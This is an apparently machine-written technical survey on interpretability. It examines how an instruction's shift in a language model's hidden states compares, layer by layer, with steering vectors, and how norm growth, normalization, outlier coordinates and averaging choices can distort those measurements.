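# Layer-by-layer agreement between prompt-induced activation shifts and steering vectors

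## What is compared: prompt shifts, steering vectors and the layers between input and output

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, passing each token through a stack of layers to predict the next. Users can change the model's behavior without retraining it by writing an instruction into the prompt. They can also leave the prompt unchanged and add a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal states while it runs. This second method is called activation steering.

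An instruction in the prompt also changes these internal states. At any layer, one can subtract the states without the instruction from the states with it and check whether the difference points the same way as the steering vector. This matters in practice because developers have begun to use such vectors to monitor models. Anthropic's research summary *Persona vectors* (2025) proposes measuring how active a character-trait vector is during a conversation, to detect when a model drifts towards flattery or malice. Such monitoring works only to the extent that prompts move the states along the vector.

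### The residual stream and relative depth

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe a transformer's computation as a running sum. The model first turns each token into a vector. Each layer then computes two outputs and adds both to that vector. The attention block mixes in information from the current and earlier tokens, while the feed-forward block works on one token's vector alone. For a single token at layer $l$:

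$$h_l = h_{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_l + \mathrm{FFN}_l$$

The running vector is called the residual stream, and its value at layer $l$, written $h_l$, is the token's hidden state at that layer. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model used repeatedly in this literature, the stream has 3,584 dimensions and passes through 28 layers, according to *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026). After the last layer, a matrix converts the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

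Each layer adds to the stream instead of overwriting it, so an early contribution stays until a later layer adds something that cancels it. An instruction at the start of a conversation can affect later tokens only through attention. Modern models give each block a copy of the vector rescaled to a standard size. The vector in the stream is not rescaled, and its length usually grows with depth.

Models differ in their number of layers, so researchers often compare them by relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the total and runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the output. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) reports that steering worked best at layer 15 in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and at layer 29 in one with 70 billion. These models have 32 and 80 layers, so the relative depths are about 0.47 and 0.36, which puts the larger model's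 best layer closer to the input despite its higher number. Two models may still not perform the same computation at the same relative depth. Some code also counts layers from 0 and some from 1, so a one-layer difference between two studies may only reflect the numbering.

### The prompt-induced shift

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, give the definition that fits the question best. Let $x$ be a prompt, $x'$ the same prompt with an instruction added, and $y$ a response. The shift at layer $l$ on response token $i$ is

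$$\Delta_l(i) = h_l(i \mid x', y) - h_l(i \mid x, y)$$

The response has to be the same text in both terms, because otherwise the hidden states would differ simply because the words differ. Heyman and Vandeputte let the model write $y$ under the instruction, then run that response through the model again after the plain prompt. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a stricter variant. The model writes one response under a neutral system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation), and the experimenters run it after two opposite system prompts, one framing the speaker as reckless and the other framing the same speaker as cautious. They compare hashes of the token identifiers to check that the response did not change.

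The choice of $y$ probably matters. A response written under a "be sycophantic" instruction is already sycophantic, so even the plain-prompt pass contains evidence of the trait, and the measured shift may be smaller than it would be on neutral text. According to its conference summary, *Steer Like the LLM* covers only single instructions, whereas the system prompts of deployed products often contain many.

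Written this way, a prompt is a kind of steering, since adding $\Delta_l(i)$ to the plain-prompt states reproduces the instructed states at layer $l$ exactly. But $\Delta_l(i)$ varies with the token and the text, while an ordinary steering vector is one direction for every input. Heyman and Vandeputte list two assumptions under which this difference disappears: the shifts at a layer all lie along a single direction, and they have the same length on every token. The length assumption fails in their measurements. An agreement curve would show how far the direction assumption holds at each layer.

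There is also a theoretical reason to expect some similarity between prompt shifts and steering vectors. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) proves that, in a single attention layer, adding the right vector to one existing token's state gives exactly the same output as adding a prompt token. The proof leaves out positional effects and normalization and holds the surrounding states fixed, so it does not extend to a full forward pass. The required vector also depends on the query (the state that is gathering information), so it can differ from one query to another.

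### Accumulated and local shifts

The formula above measures the instruction's total effect up to layer $l$, because its baseline is a pass without the instruction. Heyman and Vandeputte call this the accumulated effect, and they call the part the instruction contributes at one layer the local effect. To isolate the local effect, they feed the instructed states from layer $l-1$ into layer $l$, but replace the states of the instruction's tokens with states from an uninstructed pass. The local shift is the layer's original output minus its output after this replacement.

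The accumulated shift is more than a pile of local ones. Write $H$ for the states of all tokens that both passes share, with a prime for the instructed pass, and $F_l$ for what layer $l$ adds when the instruction's tokens are swapped out. The definitions then give

$$\Delta_l = \Delta_{l-1} + \big[F_l(H'_{l-1}) - F_l(H_{l-1})\big] + \Delta_l^{\mathrm{loc}}$$

The shift at each layer combines the shift carried over from the layer below, the layer's response to states that are already altered, and a new contribution from the instruction's tokens. The bracketed term can change the direction of the accumulated shift even at a layer where the instruction itself contributes nothing. Agreement could therefore fall near the output, long after the model has stopped using the prompt.

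The shift to compare depends on the steering method. A vector added at a single layer has to reproduce the prompt's whole effect up to that layer, so it corresponds to the accumulated shift. Vectors added at every layer correspond to the local shifts.

### Steering vectors and the persona-vector recipe

Most steering methods replace the hidden state $h_l$ with $h_l + \alpha v_l$, where $v_l$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is a strength that the experimenter sets. The most common way to find $v_l$ is the difference in means, which is the average hidden state over examples that show some property minus the average over examples that do not.

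Persona vectors apply this to character traits. Anthropic's pipeline starts from a trait's name and a short description, and its developers worked mainly with evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The version that Heyman and Vandeputte ran uses five instructions that call for the trait, five that call for its opposite, and 20 training questions. Pairing each instruction with each question gives 100 prompts per side, and the model writes ten responses to each prompt. A second language model scores the 1,000 responses per side, and the pipeline discards any that are incoherent or don't follow their instruction.

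The rest of the recipe, as *Persona Matters* (2026) sets it out, is arithmetic. The experimenters run each surviving response through the model with its prompt, record the hidden states at every layer and average over the response's tokens. Then, at each layer,

$$v_l = \mathrm{mean}(h_l \mid \text{trait}) - \mathrm{mean}(h_l \mid \text{opposite})$$

According to *SYNC* (2026), averaging over the response suits a persona because the persona is present throughout the response, and the subtraction cancels what the two sides share.

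Prompts produce both persona vectors and prompt-induced shifts, so some agreement between them follows from how they are built. However, the vector contrasts an instruction with its opposite, while the shift contrasts an instruction with its absence. The two sides of the vector's contrast are also different texts, so the vector captures the effect of sycophantic words as well as the effect of a request for sycophancy. Agreement would be harder to attribute to the construction for a vector made from other material, such as one that an optimizer trains with the model's weights frozen, which *SYNC* also describes.

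### Cosine and projection

The cosine compares direction only:

$$\cos(\Delta_l, v_l) = \frac{\Delta_l \cdot v_l}{\|\Delta_l\|\,\|v_l\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. In thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly always close to right angles. For random directions in a 3,584-dimensional space, the cosine typically has a magnitude of around 0.017. A cosine of 0.2 is well above that, although real hidden states are much less evenly spread than random vectors.

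The projection, $\Delta_l \cdot v_l / \|v_l\|$, is the length of the shift along the steering direction. Doubling the shift doubles the projection but does not change the cosine. A projection that increases through the layers may therefore mean that the shift is more closely aligned with the steering vector, or that it is longer but no better aligned.

### Comparisons that are easy to confuse

The same-layer comparison takes the cosine between the prompt-induced shift at each layer and the steering vector from that layer, $\cos(\Delta_l, v_l)$. This is the comparison needed to measure layer-by-layer agreement. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) makes a similar comparison by adding a vector at one layer and taking the cosine between the resulting shift at each later layer and that layer's own vector, but the shift comes from steering rather than an instruction. More often, studies report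 the same-layer comparison at only one layer. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) compares the shifts caused by persona prompts with three empathy directions at layer 15, and finds that about 97 per cent of the shifts' squared length lies outside the space those directions span. Because it makes this comparison at only one layer, it cannot show where agreement peaks across layers.

A fixed-vector comparison takes the steering vector from one layer $k$, often the layer where steering works best, and computes its cosine similarity with the shift at every layer, $\cos(\Delta_l, v_k)$. Using a single vector can by itself produce a peak near layer $k$. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), which builds its vectors from contrasting pairs of examples, reports that vectors from neighbouring layers resemble one another more than vectors from distant layers do. A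 prompt shift that agreed equally well with every layer's own vector would therefore still tend to score highest near layer $k$. Experimenters usually choose $k$ from the middle of the model, so the peak would appear there.

A raw-state comparison skips the subtraction and takes the cosine between the hidden state and the vector. The Llama 2 study does this to colour tokens by their similarity to a layer-13 vector, which is a sensible way to see where a behaviour appears in a text, but it reveals little about an instruction's effect. In a toy two-dimensional model, suppose the state is (20, 0) without the instruction and (20, 2) with it, and the steering vector is (0, 1). The shift is (0, 2), and its cosine with the vector is 1. The cosine of the instructed state with the vector is only about 0.1, because most of the state lies along the first dimension, which the instruction doesn't change.

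The projection of the instructed state onto a steering vector, minus that of the plain state, equals the projection of the shift. Raw cosines do not have this property. Anthropic's researchers measured how strongly a range of system prompts activated a persona vector before the response began. If their measure is a projection, the differences between prompts are shifts along that vector.

Other layerwise curves don't include a prompt-induced shift. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) plots, for each layer, the average cosine between pairs of the contrastive differences from which a steering vector could be made. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures the cosine between individual differences and the steering vector. Both measure how consistent the examples are with each other, but even perfectly consistent examples can point in a direction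 along which an instruction never shifts the activations.

### Which token

Every quantity so far depends on which token positions the hidden states come from. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (Cheng and Kriegeskorte, 2026) uses the final token of the prompt, just before the model begins to answer. Persona vectors use an average over the response. *Persona Matters* computes three versions (the prompt average, the response average and the last prompt token) and uses the response average in its experiments.

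At the last prompt token, the model has not yet written anything, so its activations mostly concern what to do next. An average over response tokens also includes the content of the answer, and it hides how the prompt's influence varies from token to token. If a study takes its prompt shift at the last prompt token and its steering vector from response averages, a low cosine similarity may come from the mismatch of positions, so a layer profile is hard to interpret without its token position.

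### The three-phase claim and its two readings

The conjecture is that the cosine similarity between an instruction's accumulated shift and the steering vector for the same behaviour, measured at the same layer, rises through the early layers, peaks in the middle and falls near the output. The closest published curves measure related quantities, not this cosine.

One interpretation of this shape is that the early layers are still processing what the tokens mean, the middle layers hold an abstract representation of the behaviour that prompts and steering vectors both engage, and the last layers turn that representation into next words that depend on the sentence. Several findings give some support to this. The Llama 2 study suggests that once a model has extracted an abstract concept, the concept's representation "converges" and stays more consistent over the following layers. *Patterns and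 Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* takes its best steering layers as support for the idea that early-to-middle layers process high-level concepts. Cheng and Kriegeskorte cite earlier work in which intermediate layers have especially informative representations and later layers contribute more directly to prediction. But much of this evidence concerns where steering works or what a layer encodes, and an instruction could change behaviour through the same layers along a different direction.

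The other reading attributes some or all of the shape to scale and measurement. In the early layers a prompt changes the hidden state very little, and noise in the estimate of a small shift pushes its cosine with any other vector towards zero, even if the underlying direction is right. In later layers, growing norms and the rescaling before each block can alter how much a shift affects the next layer, and a few dimensions with very large values can dominate the cosine. Comparing every layer with one fixed vector from the middle of the model also produces a peak. Both readings could be partly right, since the model could have a real shared representation even if the curve's early rise is mostly an effect of noise. If an experimenter changes the normalization, the token position or the source of the vector, a peak caused by a shared representation should stay at roughly the same depth, but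 one caused by measurement should not.

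## How growing norms and normalization can change the curve

In most models, the length (norm) of hidden states grows from layer to layer, so a layer profile compares vectors of very different sizes. In GPT-2 XL, an older open model with 48 layers, the norm of a token's state grows by about 4.5 per cent a layer through most of the network. The effect on an agreement curve depends on the kind of growth. A layer that scales all directions equally increases the projection but doesn't change the cosine, while a layer that adds new content to the prompt shift but not to the steering vector lowers the cosine.

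### Growth by a common factor

Suppose a layer multiplies every hidden state by the same positive number $c$. This covers the states with the instruction, the states without it, and the states that go into the steering vector. The shift becomes $c\Delta_l$ and the vector becomes $cv_l$. The cosine stays the same, because the factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator:

$$\cos(c\Delta_l, cv_l) = \frac{c^2\,\Delta_l \cdot v_l}{c\|\Delta_l\|\; c\|v_l\|} = \cos(\Delta_l, v_l)$$

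The projection keeps one factor of $c$:

$$\frac{(c\Delta_l)\cdot(cv_l)}{\|cv_l\|} = c\,\frac{\Delta_l \cdot v_l}{\|v_l\|}$$

If a study skips the division by the vector's length and plots the plain dot product, the factor is $c^2$.

A norm that grows 4.5 per cent a layer increases by a factor of $1.045^{48} \approx 8.3$ over 48 layers. If a shift kept the same direction and stayed a fixed fraction of the state's norm, its projection would therefore be about eight times larger at the end than at the start, and its dot product about 68 times larger. In GPT-2 XL, the steady rate holds only from about layer 5 to layer 41, which gives a factor of 4.9. Dividing each projection by the average norm of the states at its layer removes this growth.

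Real growth need not be common to both passes. Let the plain state grow by a factor $g$ and the instructed state by a slightly different factor $g'$. The shift after the layer is

$$g'h' - gh = g(h' - h) + (g' - g)h'$$

where $h'$ is the instructed state and $h$ the plain one. The last term points along the state itself. It can be large even when $g'$ and $g$ are nearly equal, because the state is usually much longer than the shift. Take a plain state of (100, 0), an instructed state of (100, 1) and a steering vector of (0, 1), so that the cosine starts at 1. If the instructed state then grows by 5 per cent and the plain one does not grow at all, the shift becomes (5, 1.05) and the cosine drops to 0.21. The steering-relevant part of the shift has not shrunk. So the cosine is immune to growth only when the two passes grow alike.

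### Why the norm grows

Write $f_l$ for everything a layer adds to the state $h_l$. The squared norm after the addition is

$$\|h_l + f_l\|^2 = \|h_l\|^2 + 2\,h_l \cdot f_l + \|f_l\|^2$$

An addition at right angles to the state makes the middle term zero and still lengthens the state. An addition shortens the state only if it points far enough backwards. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, argue that layers are unlikely to keep producing such additions in a high-dimensional space, so growth follows from the additive design itself. They also expect many additions to point partly along the state, which lengthens it faster, because each layer takes the state as its input.

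The cosine depends heavily on whether a layer's addition points along the state or across it. A layer can lengthen the state by 4.5 per cent by adding a vector along it that is 4.5 per cent as long, or one at right angles that is about 30 per cent as long. The addition at right angles also turns the state by about 17 degrees. Both change the norm by the same amount, so an eight-fold rise in the norm is compatible with a state that barely turned and with one that turned at every layer.

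*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers* (Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2025) works through a simple model in which every layer adds an independent random vector of length one. The expected squared norm after $L$ layers is then $L$, so the norm grows roughly as $\sqrt{L}$. After 48 layers the norm is about 6.9, not far from the 8.3 that steady growth of 4.5 per cent per layer would give. Between layers 24 and 48, however, the norm grows by a factor of 1.4 in the random model, compared with 2.9 under steady percentage growth. A projection curve would therefore flatten near the output in the random model and steepen there under steady percentage growth.

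Franke and colleagues use the model to argue that a late layer has to write a longer vector to have any influence on the accumulated state. When they trained an ordinary GPT with half a billion parameters on 10 billion tokens, the deeper layers did receive inputs with larger norms. The design that holds every state at a fixed length removed the effect, and their own approximation, which needs less computation, reduced it.

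A related hypothesis is that norm growth helps the model reduce the influence of old content. Each block reads a rescaled copy of the state, so adding longer new vectors shrinks the relative size of what earlier layers wrote. This may be easier than writing the exact negative of that content. If so, an instruction's early contribution would become a shrinking part of the state unless later layers renewed it. The evidence for this hypothesis is thin, and there are other possible explanations for the growth.

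### Measured growth, model by model

| Model | Layers | Reported growth of the state's norm | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | about 4.5 per cent a layer | layers 5 to 41 |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 4.3 times | range analysed |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 1.5 times | range analysed |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36 | 4.4 times | range analysed |

The three totals come from *Intrinsic Structure* (2026), for which Dhor and Chen ran Wikipedia text through the models to study how states evolve with depth. The totals differ a good deal. Gemma's norm rises by half, so norm growth alone would give a projection curve for Gemma much less slope than one for Qwen.

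These totals are rough. Dhor and Chen also give growth factors per layer of 1.111 for GPT-2 small, 1.077 for Gemma and 1.326 for Qwen, but these do not compound to the totals. At 1.326 a layer, Qwen would reach its total of 4.4 times in just over five layers. At 1.111 a layer, GPT-2 small would need about 14 layers to reach 4.3 times, and it has only 12. The factors may describe growth at a single layer. If the totals cover the depths Dhor and Chen sampled, from a quarter to three quarters of the way through each model, average growth would be about 28 per cent a layer in GPT-2 small, 3 per cent in Gemma and 9 per cent in Qwen.

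*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger increase, with the mean norm in LLaMA-3.2-1B rising from 9.26 at layer 0 to 941.86 at layer 31, a factor of about 100. However, LLaMA-3.2-1B has only 16 layers. The numbers may come from one of the 32-layer Llama models that Liu and colleagues also studied, where layer 31 is the last layer counting from zero, or they may be correct for LLaMA-3.2-1B but have the wrong layer label.

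There are other reasons to be cautious about that paper's account of growth. The figure it cites for the trend shows how far the states of harmful prompts lie from their common centre, and this spread can grow without the norm growing at the same rate. For additions aligned with the state, the paper derives $\|h_{l+1}\| \approx \|h_l\|\sqrt{1 + \|f_l\|^2/\|h_l\|^2}$, but this formula leaves out the middle term of the expansion above, so it describes additions at right angles to the state. For aligned additions the factor is $1 + \|f_l\|/\|h_l\|$. The hundred-fold figure should not be used to estimate the amount of norm growth that affects a curve.

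Figliolia and Millidge report that, in their experiments, standard models reach norms up to 120 times larger than those of their redesigned counterparts. This ratio compares two architectures, not two layers of one model. In some of the open models from the research group EleutherAI, the norm falls over part of the network instead of growing.

All these measurements are of hidden states, not prompt-induced shifts. A shift is the difference between two passes, so whatever the passes have in common cancels. If most of the growth is in that common part, the hidden state could become four times longer while the shift stayed the same length. The examples below therefore assume that the 4.5 per cent rate also applies to shifts. To replace that assumption, a study would have to measure the shift's length at each layer.

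### New content that the steering vector does not share

Now let the shift keep a part that lies along the steering vector, and let later layers add a part at right angles to it. If the added part is $r$ times as long as the shared part, then

$$\cos(\Delta_l, v_l) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2}}$$

If the shift starts out aligned with the steering vector and then gains a component orthogonal to it, the cosine falls. It drops from 1 to 0.71 when the new component is as long as the aligned one, to 0.45 when it is twice as long, and to 0.32 when it is three times as long. The projection onto the vector does not change. Growth by a common factor instead increases the projection and leaves the cosine unchanged.

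The same formula gives the rate of decline when the shift grows steadily but one component of it stays fixed. If the whole shift becomes 4.5 per cent longer at each layer, the fixed component makes up $1/1.045^{n}$ of its length after $n$ layers. The cosine is 0.64 after 10 layers, 0.41 after 20 and 0.27 after 30. The curve could therefore decline over many layers even if the component that an instruction added at an early layer were still fully present at layer 30.

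Such a decline needs the steering vector to stay on the old component. In a same-layer comparison the vector comes from the same layers and may grow in the same way. Two cases are possible. If the vector gains unshared content of its own, $q$ times as long as the shared part and unrelated to what the shift gained, the cosine falls faster:

$$\cos(\Delta_l, v_l) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1 + r^2)(1 + q^2)}}$$

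When both ratios equal 1, the result is 0.5. If the later layers instead add the same content to both vectors, the cosine can rise while both norms grow. This might happen if, for example, the instruction and the steering vector both led the model to prepare the same flattering words. So norm growth predicts a fall in the cosine near the output only if the later layers add different content to the two vectors, and whether they do has to be measured.

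Noise enters through the same formula, and it matters most in the early layers, where the shift is short. If the part of a shift that depends on the particular text is ten times as long as the shared part and varies independently between examples, the cosine with a single example is about 0.10. Averaging the shifts over $n$ examples shortens the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so the cosine rises to 0.71 with 100 examples and 0.95 with 1,000. If an early rise in the curve disappears when an experimenter uses more examples, the rise came from noise.

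Together, these effects can produce the whole conjectured curve without any change in the shared direction. In a toy model with 28 layers, the shared part of the shift has length 0.1 at layer 2 and length 1 from layer 10 onwards, with noise of length 0.3 at right angles to it. The cosine is 0.32 at layer 2 and 0.96 at layer 10. After layer 10, the shift grows by 4.5 per cent a layer, entirely in unshared directions, and the cosine falls to 0.43 by layer 28. The curve rises, peaks about a third of the way through and falls, even though the shared component never changes direction and doesn't shrink after layer 10. The numbers are invented, but none is extreme.

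At the embedding (the vector the model assigns to a token before any layer runs), the response tokens are identical in both passes. In models that apply position information inside attention, the shift there is therefore exactly zero and the cosine is undefined. GPT-2 instead adds a position vector to each embedding. An instruction moves the later text to new positions, so the shift is the difference between two position vectors and is unrelated to the instruction's meaning.

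In raw states, without the subtraction, the starting point can strongly shape the curve. Liu and colleagues took 450 questions from XSTest, a benchmark of needless refusals, and computed the average cosine between the questions' final-token states in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When every prompt ended in a question mark, the average fell from 1.0 to 0.6 through the layers. Without the question marks, it rose from 0.0 to 0.6. They conclude that cosines are unstable. A simple explanation is that prompts ending in the same character start from the same embedding, while prompts ending in different words do not, and the starting point matters less as the layers mix in context.

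### Subtracting before or after normalization

With RMS normalization, the version in most recent models, the rescaled copy that each block reads is

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \alpha\,\frac{h}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(h) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i h_i^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\alpha$ a learned scale. With $\alpha = 1$, every state comes out with length $\sqrt{d}$ and keeps its direction. An experimenter can subtract the plain state from the instructed one before this step or after it, and the two differences generally point in different directions.

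For a small shift, the reason is that the rescaling cancels any movement along the state. Let $\hat{h} = h/\|h\|$ be the state's direction. To first order,

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h + \Delta) - \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) \approx \frac{\alpha\sqrt{d}}{\|h\|}\Big(\Delta - (\Delta \cdot \hat{h})\,\hat{h}\Big)$$

The subtracted term is the radial component, the part of the shift that lies along the state. The remainder is the part at right angles to the state, divided by the state's length. So a shift of fixed size is smaller after normalization in layers where the states are longer.

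For example, if the plain state is (10, 0), the shift is (3, 4) and the steering direction is (1, 0), the cosine between the shift and the steering direction is 3/5 = 0.6 before normalization. The instructed state is (13, 4), with length about 13.6. Scaling both states to length one gives (1, 0) for the plain state and (0.956, 0.294) for the instructed state. The shift is now (−0.044, 0.294), and its cosine with the steering direction is about −0.15.

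The small negative value results from normalization. Two states of equal length lie on a sphere, so the straight line from one to the other points inwards. If the angle between the states is $\theta$, the cosine between their difference and the plain state is exactly $-\sin(\theta/2)$. Here the angle is about 17 degrees, which gives −0.15. After normalization, no shift can have a positive cosine with the state it started from, whatever the instruction did.

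Normalization can also raise agreement. For the same states and a steering direction of (0, 1), which is at right angles to the plain state, the cosine rises from 0.8 before normalization to 0.99 after it.

In practice the steering vector changes too, if the experimenter builds it from normalized states. Let $a$ be the cosine between the shift and the state, $b$ the cosine between the steering vector and the state, and $\cos_\perp$ the cosine between what is left of each after removing its radial component. The raw cosine is then

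$$\cos(\Delta, v) = ab + \sqrt{(1 - a^2)(1 - b^2)}\,\cos_\perp$$

If the hidden state points along the first axis, the first coordinate of each vector is its radial component. A shift of (3, 4, 0) and a steering vector of (3, 0, 4) then have a raw cosine of 0.36, which falls to zero without the radial components. For the same shift and a steering vector of (−3, 4, 0), removing the radial components raises the cosine from 0.28 to 1. If the radial components vary from layer to layer, the raw and normalized curves can peak at different depths.

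There are reasons to use either version. Experimenters add steering vectors to the unnormalized stream, which is a reason to compare directions there. The next block takes the normalized state as input, so the normalized difference is closer to what can affect that block's output. The radial component still matters for later layers. As Figliolia and Millidge explain, a block gives similar outputs for two states that point the same way but differ in length, and the same output turns the longer state less. An instruction that only lengthened the state would therefore make later layers' additions smaller relative to it. In the architecture they propose, the model tracks length separately and subtracts the radial component from each layer's output, using the same formula as above, so that every layer mainly rotates the state.

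Normalization layers can also change directions in two other ways. LayerNorm subtracts the average across coordinates before rescaling, which removes another component from the shift. Many models, with either kind of normalization, also learn a separate multiplier for each coordinate. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but a multiplier of 3 on the first coordinate turns them into (3, 1) and (3, −1), whose cosine is 0.8. Activations "after normalization" can be measured before or after these multipliers are applied, and the two choices give different curves.

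### Averaging shifts of different lengths

A layer profile usually summarises many prompts and tokens, and the order of averaging and rescaling affects the result. Suppose two examples give shifts of (10, 0) and (0, 1), and the steering direction is (0, 1). The mean shift is (5, 0.5), and its cosine with the steering direction is 0.10. Scaling each shift to length one before averaging gives a mean of (0.5, 0.5) and a cosine of 0.71. Computing a cosine for each example and then averaging the cosines gives 0.5.

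Averaging raw shifts weights each example in proportion to the length of its shift. That may be what an experimenter wants, if a longer shift means the instruction had a stronger effect. But a shift can also be long because the token's state is long, and Heyman and Vandeputte found that shift lengths vary from token to token. The weights can also change with depth. If the shifts of a few tokens grow faster than the others between two layers, the mean shift turns towards them, even if no single shift has changed direction.

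The average cosine per example avoids this weighting, but the noise in each example's shift still lowers it. Adding examples makes the average more precise without raising it. In the earlier example, where the noise was ten times as long as the shared part, the average cosine would stay near 0.10 with 1,000 examples, while the cosine of the averaged shift would reach 0.95. The two kinds of curve can therefore be consistent even if one is low in the early layers and the other is high.

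The first token of a sequence needs separate treatment. It has no earlier tokens to attend to, so its state is the same with and without the instruction as long as both sequences begin with the same token. In GPT-2 XL its norm grows very steeply in the early layers. This doesn't affect a comparison of matching response tokens, which excludes the first token, but it can distort an average over the prompt's tokens, which is one way to build a persona vector. Suppose the first token's state is 50 times as long as an ordinary one and the two prompts have 50 and 100 tokens. The first token then adds one ordinary state's length to the first average and half of that to the second. The difference between the averages therefore includes half an ordinary state's length along the first token's direction, solely because one prompt has more tokens. Since the first token's growth is concentrated in certain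 layers, the distortion would be too.

### Outlier coordinates

In large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream take values far larger than the others. Tim Dettmers found values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) followed up on his work in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looking for such outliers in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 dimensions. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 over a batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. A typical layer had between 20 and 60 outliers, and the number increased with depth.

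Two vectors that agree on one such coordinate and on nothing else can have a sizeable cosine. Suppose two vectors have 1,280 dimensions, both have the value 20 in the same coordinate, and their other entries are independent random values of typical size 1. Their dot product is about 400, almost all of it from the shared coordinate, and each vector's squared length is about 1,679, so the cosine is about 0.24. Random vectors of this size typically have a cosine of magnitude about 0.03, so 0.24 would look like clear agreement. If the outlier has opposite signs in the two vectors, the cosine is about −0.24.

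Outliers affect a shift less than a raw state, because an outlier with the same value in both passes cancels in the subtraction. But if the instruction moves an outlier from 100 to 110, the shift has a value of 10 in that coordinate, which may be far larger than the changes in all the ordinary coordinates. The steering vector can also have a large value there for an unrelated reason, such as the outlier varying with response length or punctuation. Because the number of outliers grows with depth, they could raise or lower the late part of a curve. Elhage and colleagues measured states, not shifts, so the size of the effect on a prompt comparison is unknown.

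Outlier coordinates add to the length of the state, so rescaling by that length shrinks every other coordinate along with them. When a few outliers hold most of the squared length, the state points nearly along those coordinates, so removing the radial component also removes much of their change. A normalized curve can therefore differ from a raw one even where the ordinary coordinates behave the same in both.

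Elhage and colleagues mainly wanted to know why large values line up with individual coordinates, since a transformer could in principle store its information along any set of directions. They measured kurtosis, which indicates how heavy a distribution's tails are. If no coordinate were special, the entries of a state should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured values were far higher, and randomly rotating the same states lowered them to almost exactly 3.

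They then tested several possible causes of the outliers. Replacing LayerNorm with RMS normalization, which treats all coordinates alike, didn't remove them and may even have made the tails slightly heavier. Rotating the finished model barely changed its loss, which is evidence against the idea that the model needs its large values in separate coordinates to protect numerical precision. When they trained a model with one fixed rotation between the stream and its layers' computation, the heavy tails appeared in the coordinates where the layers compute and not in the stream. They think the most likely cause is Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales updates one coordinate at a time, but they don't claim to have proven this.

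A few directions hold a large part of the states' length, and this distorts cosines whether or not those directions align with coordinates, because rotating all states leaves every cosine unchanged. Alignment makes the distortion easier to correct, since an experimenter can find those directions by inspecting individual coordinates and then drop them or scale them down. Without this alignment, the same distortion could be present and harder to find. Figliolia and Millidge report that their architecture reduces outliers in the residual stream, so some newer models may have less of the problem.

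### The last hidden state that software returns

Researchers often extract hidden states with Hugging Face's Transformers library. It can return a list of one state for the embedding and one for each layer, so GPT-2 small, with 12 layers, gives 13 states. Models such as GPT-2 apply one more normalization after the final layer, just before the matrix that scores the next token, and the last state in the list could be from before or after this normalization.

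Hugging Face's *Model outputs* documentation warns that the last entry of the list does not always match `last_hidden_state`, because some models normalize or otherwise process the final state when they return it. It does not name those models. A user asked about GPT-2 on the company's forum, in *Last layer hidden state*, but got no answer there. So the documentation does not support a general rule about whether the last entry is already normalized.

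An experimenter can check whether the last entry of a model's `hidden_states` has been through the final normalization by comparing it with `last_hidden_state`. If the base model applies that normalization itself, as GPT-2's does, and the two are equal, the entry is normalized. If they differ, the entry may be the raw output of the last layer. Recording the final layer's output directly while the model runs makes this check unnecessary.

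If the last entry is normalized and the others are not, a layer profile has a break at its final point. Normalization sets the state's length to $\sqrt{d}$ before any learned multiplier, which is about 60 in a model with 3,584 dimensions. If the raw state was 400 long, this alone would shrink the projection by a factor of nearly 7. The cosine also loses its radial component in a single step, which took it from 0.6 to −0.15 in the worked example above. A drop that appears only at the last point may therefore come from the library's choice of what to return, but a decline that begins several layers earlier cannot.

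## Passive measurements of prompt shifts against steering directions

The four studies in this section measure quantities close to the cosine between an instruction's activation shift and the same layer's steering vector, but none plots that cosine at every layer. Two follow a related quantity through every layer, one samples four depths, and one works at a single layer. All four compare recorded states or directions, so they cannot show whether the layer with the closest match also controls behaviour.

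How much a close match means depends on how the experimenters built the steering vector, because some recipes guarantee a match.

### Agreement built in by construction

Suppose an experimenter runs the same text after "be sycophantic" and after "be blunt", and uses the difference between the two sets of hidden states as a steering vector. The experimenter then checks whether "be sycophantic" moves the states along that vector. Write $\Delta^+$ for the average shift from the sycophantic instruction and $\Delta^-$ for the average shift from the blunt one, both measured against no instruction. The uninstructed states cancel, so the steering vector is exactly $\Delta^+ - \Delta^-$. If the two shifts are equally long and have a cosine of $s$ with each other, then

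$$\cos(\Delta^+,\ \Delta^+ - \Delta^-) = \sqrt{\frac{1-s}{2}}$$

When the two shifts are at right angles, $s$ is 0 and the cosine is 0.71. Instructions that are not opposites, such as "be sycophantic" and "answer in French", would also give 0.71 if their shifts were unrelated. The subtraction alone produces this value, which would otherwise suggest strong agreement in a space with thousands of dimensions.

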